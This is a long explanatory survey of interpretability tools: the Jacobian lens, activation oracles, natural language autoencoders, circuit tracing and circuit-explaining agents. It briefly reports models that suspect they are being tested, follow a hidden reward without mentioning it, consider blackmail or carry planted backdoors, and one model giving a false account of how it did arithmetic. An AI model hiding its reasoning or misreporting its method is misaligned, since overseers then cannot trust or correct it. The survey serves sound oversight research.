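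On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, replacing the concept in that step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap to several questions. For example, if "China" replaces "France", the model should give China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Number words had the lowest success rate, and most failures overall came where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

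The researchers found that swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17 percent. If the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", so that swapping it just pushed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda considers the result good evidence against this explanation, although the two swaps were about equally effective in some prompts from his own replication on Qwen3.6-27B.

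The lens directions also affect the model's answers much more than their share of the variance suggests. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a second representation of the intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split it into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce, usually 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the relevant lens directions fixed.

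But much of the model's computation doesn't use these directions. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the model was asked to continue the passage, the same swap had no such effect and it kept writing in Spanish, even though the lens showed "Spanish" during that task too. While Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text at the right column, the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed the answer to 65. A researcher who relied on the lens would not have found the curve that Gurnee and colleagues discovered in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

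### What a lens leaves out

Nanda calls the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, and he replicated the core results in Qwen3.6-27B. He is less sure of the finer claims about its properties and takes no strong position on the comparison with theories of human consciousness. He regards the J-lens as a crude approximation of that memory that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He expects it to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a particular investigation.

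The lens's most obvious limitation is that it can name only concepts that are single tokens. When a model was considering blackmail, the fragments "black" and "ext" topped the list. Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no token for twenty-two, though they may well have a direction for it. The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers nearly all of them are noise.

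Anthropic's researchers tried two extensions, a template lens and an oracle lens. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then used the average activation at the end of those passages to derive a direction for each word. This lens read "blackmail" as a single word, but like the tuned lens it sometimes skipped to the answer. The oracle lens takes more compute and proposes whole phrases. It explained 31% of the variance in activations after rescaling. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which expands a first-token clue into candidate phrases and scores each one against the activation.

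An empty readout can also result from the choice of lens. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass on.

Their work also helps explain why such a rough average works at all. Across a span of 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, the averaged Jacobian's top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time. But on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it still carried "Italy" across that span. Most effects of an activation differ from prompt to prompt and cancel in the average, while the few consistent ones survive. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach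 a compatible conclusion through mathematical analysis, finding that the lens favours what they call coherent features. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the readout mostly reflects a few concepts and the near future. The lens could therefore miss an important concept that the model uses differently in every context.

The J-lens may be a poor fit for small models. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 sequences. Anthropic's own J-lens also matched the model's answer less well than the logit lens did through most of the network, but the post reports that the J-lens did worse even on the task that should have favoured it.

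### Asking questions about an activation

A second language model can give longer answers if it is trained to take activations as input. *LatentQA* defined this task and a way to get training data for it. For example, a hidden instruction might tell an assistant to talk like a pirate. Researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the answer because they know the instruction. The second model, called the decoder, then learns to answer from the activations alone.

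Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mixture so that the decoder could handle questions unlike those it had seen. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one recorded activation v to the vector h at each placeholder:

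h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), then v becomes (0, 5) and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

The training data had about a million examples, in three parts. The first was question-and-answer pairs about hidden instructions, as in *LatentQA*. The second turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The third trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded, which needs no labels and works on any text. Although the oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, they could recover some facts, including secret words, that a model had learned through fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

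All the training questions have answers that somebody could look up in the text or the instructions. Researchers have no such answers for whether a model suspected that it was being tested, or why it chose one plan over another. When they ask an oracle about these things, they rely on it to generalise from questions about tone and sentiment. A label may also depend on information that is in the text but not in the chosen activation, in which case training rewards the oracle for guessing well.

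An oracle can guess its answer from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, a problem in which the oracle reconstructs the words around the activation and answers from those. Training it to predict neighbouring tokens gives it practice at this reconstruction. A correct answer produced this way reveals nothing about the model's thinking that a reader couldn't get from the transcript.

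The question can also bias the oracle's answer. Asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can answer yes because the question made that plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question changed oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced a false explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had a simple training recipe, which probably made such problems worse.

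Vague answers are common too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. As a partial remedy, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those on which enough of the samples agree. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle has not learned to put into words, so a concept missing from an answer may still be present in the activation.

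### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, remove the need for an answer key. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor has to turn z back into the activation without seeing the original. The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

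where R is the reconstructor. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If another leads to (0, 1), it is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to get closer to h from whatever the verbalizer wrote.

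The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer of interest. The original model wasn't trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so a plain copy writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be attending to there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explained a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Training on reconstruction then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models they studied.

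The descriptions also became more informative about things the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the whole text would probably do well on all these tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B essays in English and asked for the writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The same was true for questions about the age of a blog's author and the period of a book. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

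Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can also edit a description and see how the edit affects the model. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always replied with an even one and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activation at the end of that line said that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two activations. They averaged this difference over five descriptions and added the result to the model's activation at that token.

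Odd answers became much more frequent, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The model still always replied with a number. An earlier experiment had changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but the edited text in that case contained the word the model went on to write. This edit changed only the reward, and the model's choice of number followed from it, which is good evidence that this part of the description matched something the model used. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 picks an even number, and the researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

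### Fluent and false

The descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a text on Korean history named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. Another, of a short poem, quoted an introductory sentence that didn't exist. Researchers can easily catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no comparable record of a model's thoughts. A description of Opus 4.6 in a safety test reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but the verbalizer wrote those words and may have invented the thought, as it invents quotations.

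Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant throughout training, while the prose steadily got worse. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Training could also produce a private code, in which the two models pass information through odd wording that means nothing to a person. Some early runs without the warm start did collapse into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow with training. Cutting a description to a few sentences hurt reconstruction more, as expected,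 because it removes information.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a deeper objection that these tests can't settle. A description can identify the right activation without being true of it. Suppose the verbalizer mentions the same king whenever a text concerns Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that the king's name signals Korean history and rebuild the activation well, even if the king never appears in the text. The paraphrase and the French translation would both keep the name, so the reconstruction would still work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges the faithfulness of each claim separately instead of relying on the reconstruction score of the whole description.

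Descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders over 500 rounds of training, and results on all their tests improved over the first 100. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, although the reconstruction score was still rising. These details probably did little to help reconstruct the activation, so details that helped more replaced them. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing this throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The researchers now do it only in a short final phase, and only for claims that a judge can check against the input text.

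Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two rules to read the results. They trust themes more than details, because a theme such as "this concerns Korean dynastic records" is more often right than a detail such as a king's name or a quotation. They also give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, since true claims recur more often than false ones. They derived both rules from claims about the text, so applying the rules to claims about what the model was thinking assumes that they hold equally well there.

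### Choosing a readout

The J-lens is the better choice for a first look because it takes less compute. A lens fitted on just ten sequences beats the logit and tuned lenses on Anthropic's tests, and each readout then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. A researcher can therefore scan every token of a long transcript for single words that seem out of place. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models.

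An oracle suits a researcher who already has a precise question, ideally one whose answer they can check another way. Training one for Qwen3-8B took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on a single high-end chip. If labelled examples of the property exist, a probe takes even less compute and leaves less room for made-up answers.

The autoencoder is most useful when nobody knows what to ask. In one audit, its descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had taken an English-speaking user for a Russian, which few people would have thought to ask about. But raising the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Smaller versions are less capable. Neuronpedia's version for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights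 worked for simple concepts but not for planning in poetry.

Averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them takes less compute, but whether it works depends on how long the concept lasts. Bazzani and Mossing tested averaging on models hiding a secret word and on replies in which Qwen3-8B had made something up. Signs of the secret word were concentrated at the start of the reply, so they faded as the averaged stretch grew. Signs of fabrication ran through the whole invented passage, so they became clearer until the stretch was longer than the passage.

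All of these tools can describe only what can be put into words. For instance, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to express the backdoor's trigger in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether an autoencoder would find such a trigger, and a method that works directly on the activations may work better for such triggers.

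## Tracing how a network computes its answer

The Jacobian lens can reveal that a model represents "spider" on its way to answering 8, but not how the model got from a phrase about webs to "spider", or from "spider" to 8. To explain those steps, researchers look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that together carry out a computation. One of the best-understood circuits is in a tiny network that only does addition.

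### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and scored all 113 possible answers. It had 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

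To the network, the numbers were just separate tokens, with nothing to show that 5 follows 4. During training it arranged them around circles. At a frequency k, the embedding represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is k/113 of a full turn. As with the days of the week, adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

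cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and feed-forward parts compute these. The last matrices then score each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. One step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give

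cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The seven answers score as follows:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the right answer scores barely higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of a full turn. The network therefore used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the answer that is wrong by 8 gets a total of about 1.4, and the right answer gets 5.

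The researchers checked this account at each stage. At k = 14, one of the quantities computed from the neurons by the output matrices was 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which by the first identity is almost exactly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the network's loss substantially, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

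The output matrices use ten directions of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The account is less complete for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but fitted the other 79 less well.

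Knowing the circuit also let the researchers explain grokking, a delayed jump in how well a network handles new examples. The network soon memorised its training pairs but kept failing on new ones until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it suddenly began to get them right. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone. They found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, and that the jump came when the network lost what it had memorised.

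### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same task by a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the clock, and describes a second method, the pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The pizza method also places the numbers on circles, but attention then simply averages the two points. Their midpoint lies along the line at half the combined angle, so the feed-forward part has to double the angle. The midpoint also moves towards the centre as a and b get further apart around the circle, which weakens the score:

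|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the modulo 7 example, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 because 5 and 4 are neighbours. The right answer to 5 + 1 scores only 0.22, so the network needs other frequencies to make up for the low score. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, so researchers can tell the methods apart by checking whether the scores depend on a − b.

Small transformers whose attention is fixed in advance learn the pizza algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one network can contain both the pizza and the clock. Perfect answers don't show which algorithm a network uses. Finding the numbers arranged in a circle doesn't either, since both algorithms start that way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that researchers had confirmed one step of the pizza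 algorithm, the doubling of the angle, only by listing the feed-forward part's output for every input, without explaining how its neurons did it.

Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to require a more complicated algorithm, because earlier researchers had found that networks used nearly all the frequencies for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that it looked complicated only because the numbers were in the wrong order. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 5 × 4 is 3⁵ × 3⁴ = 3⁹, which is the same as 3³, or 6. Multiplying the numbers only requires adding their exponents. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the network's embedding used just a few frequencies, and its algorithm was again addition on a circle. Othello-GPT had looked messy for a similar reason, until researchers described the pieces as "mine" and "yours"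 instead of "black" and "white".

### From attention heads to features

The classic early example of a circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary" when both names appeared earlier in the text. Kevin Wang and colleagues published it in 2022. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others signal that this name should be skipped, and others copy the remaining name. The researchers worked this out largely by hand, patching one part of the model after another. Later programs automated the search for the important parts, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified some of the features that the heads use to communicate.

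A circuit made of whole attention heads is a coarse description, because one head can do several unrelated jobs. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are more specific, but it is hard to trace one latent's effect on another through a feed-forward layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each latent is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so one latent's effect depends on what else is active. They instead use a transcoder, a wider substitute for the feed-forward layer in which only a few units are active at a time. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself.

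*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure that uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how a model produced one token of its output.

1. Replace the feed-forward layers with a transcoder. In their version, each unit, which they call a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
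2. Run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns, along with the rescaling of activations between layers. Wherever the transcoder gets a layer's output wrong, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Compute the direct effects. With the other nonlinear steps frozen, the effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. Prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically cuts their number to a tenth, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%.
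5. Label the remaining features, and group by hand those that play the same role.
6. Change the features in the original model, and see whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

To illustrate step 3, suppose a feature that makes the model output "Austin" has two main inputs. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.8. If an error term subtracts 0.3, the total is 3.5, and the "Texas" feature's contribution is more than half of that. The "Austin" feature is active if the total exceeds its threshold.

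The error terms make the outputs match the original model's exactly, but the two models may still work differently. The graph is therefore a hypothesis until step 6.

The researchers gave a small 18-layer model the test prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph had two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" led to features that raise the scores of all sports, and the name led to features about basketball. When the researchers suppressed either starting point, "basketball" became much less likely, but the features in the other path changed comparatively little. *Summing Up the Facts* had reported the same two influences.

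### Three cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between the two cities, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

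The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it used the intermediate step. The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut was working alongside the two-step path. The researchers found such parallel paths for almost every prompt they studied.

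In the second case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", so the model was writing towards its planned ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

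The researchers then activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the second line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one.

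The third case was 36 + 59, which the model computed along parallel paths. One path dealt only with the last digits. It contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to features for sums ending in 5. Another path added roughly 36 to roughly 60 and produced a sum near 92. Together, "ends in 5" and "near 92" give 95.

The model needs an intermediate step, such as the feature that recognises a 6 and a 9, because a feature can't recognise a sum directly by adding up its inputs and applying a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for those two pairs is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four numbers are involved. If the first two pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, although neither makes 5. The intermediate step avoids this problem by working much like a memorised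 addition table.

Interventions gave evidence that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which was about the right size but had the wrong last digit. The researchers also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

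But when asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before, and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of what it did, even when the account is sensible and the answer is right.

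The model may do some of its addition with another version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how language models represent numbers and found circles that represent the last digit and other remainders. The two accounts could describe the same computation divided into different parts, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide it.

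### How often it works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model in only half of the test cases.

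The interventions are also only a partly independent test of the graphs. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, often pushing their activations below zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Within that range, they held everything else at fixed values, so the direct effects had to match the graph. The most convincing results are therefore changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento". When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably after several layers.

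The method fails on some prompts because the transcoder has no features for them. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity is sometimes the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this works only if a researcher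 already suspects what to compare.

The largest gap is attention, because step 2 takes the attention patterns as given. In one example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the model produced "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the answer B came from the letter B in the list of options, but not how the model had picked 1945 over 1776 and 1865.

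### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill this gap. A head decides where to look by giving every earlier position a score, which depends on the activation at the current position (the query) and the activation at the earlier one (the key). If both activations are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

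score = sum over all pairs of (query feature strength × key feature strength × weight for the pair)

Suppose "about to answer a multiple-choice question" has a strength of 3 at the current position, "correct answer" has a strength of 2 at 1945, and the head's weight for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for 1945.

The researchers found this interaction in the question about the war. The relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more when a multiple-choice answer was due. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it at A or C. For "Aunt Sally", the heads attended to any name, and especially to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" for those heads only, the model named other aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of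 all heads for this effect, probably because later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending.

A score doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because positions compete for attention and one with a high score may get less than another with a higher score. The method also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

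In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what single attention heads do across a wide range of text. An earlier study had found that one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku measures the width of lines. They found that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. These three behaviours accounted for most of what they saw, but their description of the year behaviour was incomplete. When they substituted different years into the same sentence, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in its attention patterns or features.

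Another head seemed to detect the item that didn't belong in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. The head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city in 98% of the sentences. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text.

In one passage about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had placed information about Zambia at "a", and the odd-one-out head was responding to that information. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The words alone could not have explained why the head attended to "a". The 98% result is also a reason for caution about circuits that researchers have tested on only one kind of sentence, including the one for Mary and John.

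Other groups are looking for better units for attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both the attention and feed-forward layers with sparse units, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

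### Handing the work to AI agents

Drawing a graph is now largely automatic, but interpreting it takes a lot of human work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extended the method to models that process images, still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit. Researchers have begun to automate both finding circuits and explaining them.

*MechRL* (2026) trained an agent to find circuits by removing connections from a model while preserving a chosen behaviour. Earlier programs started from scratch for each behaviour, but this agent learned from twelve behaviours and could then find circuits for others without a new search.

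Explanations of circuits are harder to score, because researchers rarely know the right one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by testing agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. Each agent received a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It examined one component at a time, proposed a role for it, wrote code for an intervention to test the proposal, and tried again if the test failed. Finally, it had to work out what task the whole circuit performed.

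| Model running the agent | Right type of component | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for component type overstate the agents' ability, because there were only five types and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The circuits were also tiny, with two components on average. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. More recent models may well do better.

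The stronger agents usually proposed reasonable roles. They went wrong more often when testing those roles, because their plans were incomplete, their code failed or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4, for example, designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. These failures matter because circuit analysis is supposed to avoid plausible explanations that nobody has properly tested.

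Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John task out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the published answer. They also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. But other researchers had published an analysis of that circuit in 2025, so the agents may have remembered some of it.

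## Measuring how much has been explained

When an AI agent explains 8 of a circuit's 10 components, the result is easy to score because someone already knew the total. Nobody knows the total for a whole network, so researchers estimate how much they have explained by testing how well the explanation works in place of the network.

### Putting the reconstruction back

The usual first score is variance explained, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose an activation has two numbers with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that copies the first number and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but removes all the information those layers use.

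An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations perfectly without explaining anything about the network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct each activation exactly with just one latent active.

A better test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Many researchers report the result as a fidelity:

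fidelity = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2, zeros raise it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The fidelity is then (12 − 2.18) / (12 − 2), or 98.2%. The score is high largely because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

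Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, got exactly 98.2% with their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They preferred to measure how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss, which was 10% of GPT-4's. The invented example would give the same result if ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 0.18. They replaced the activations at only one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network.

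The comparable figure from 2026 is 8–27% of training compute, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues recovered when they rebuilt a much smaller model from pieces of its weights. They replaced weight matrices throughout the model, which is a harder test than replacing the activations at one layer, so the two results don't show whether methods have improved.

### What the remainder might contain

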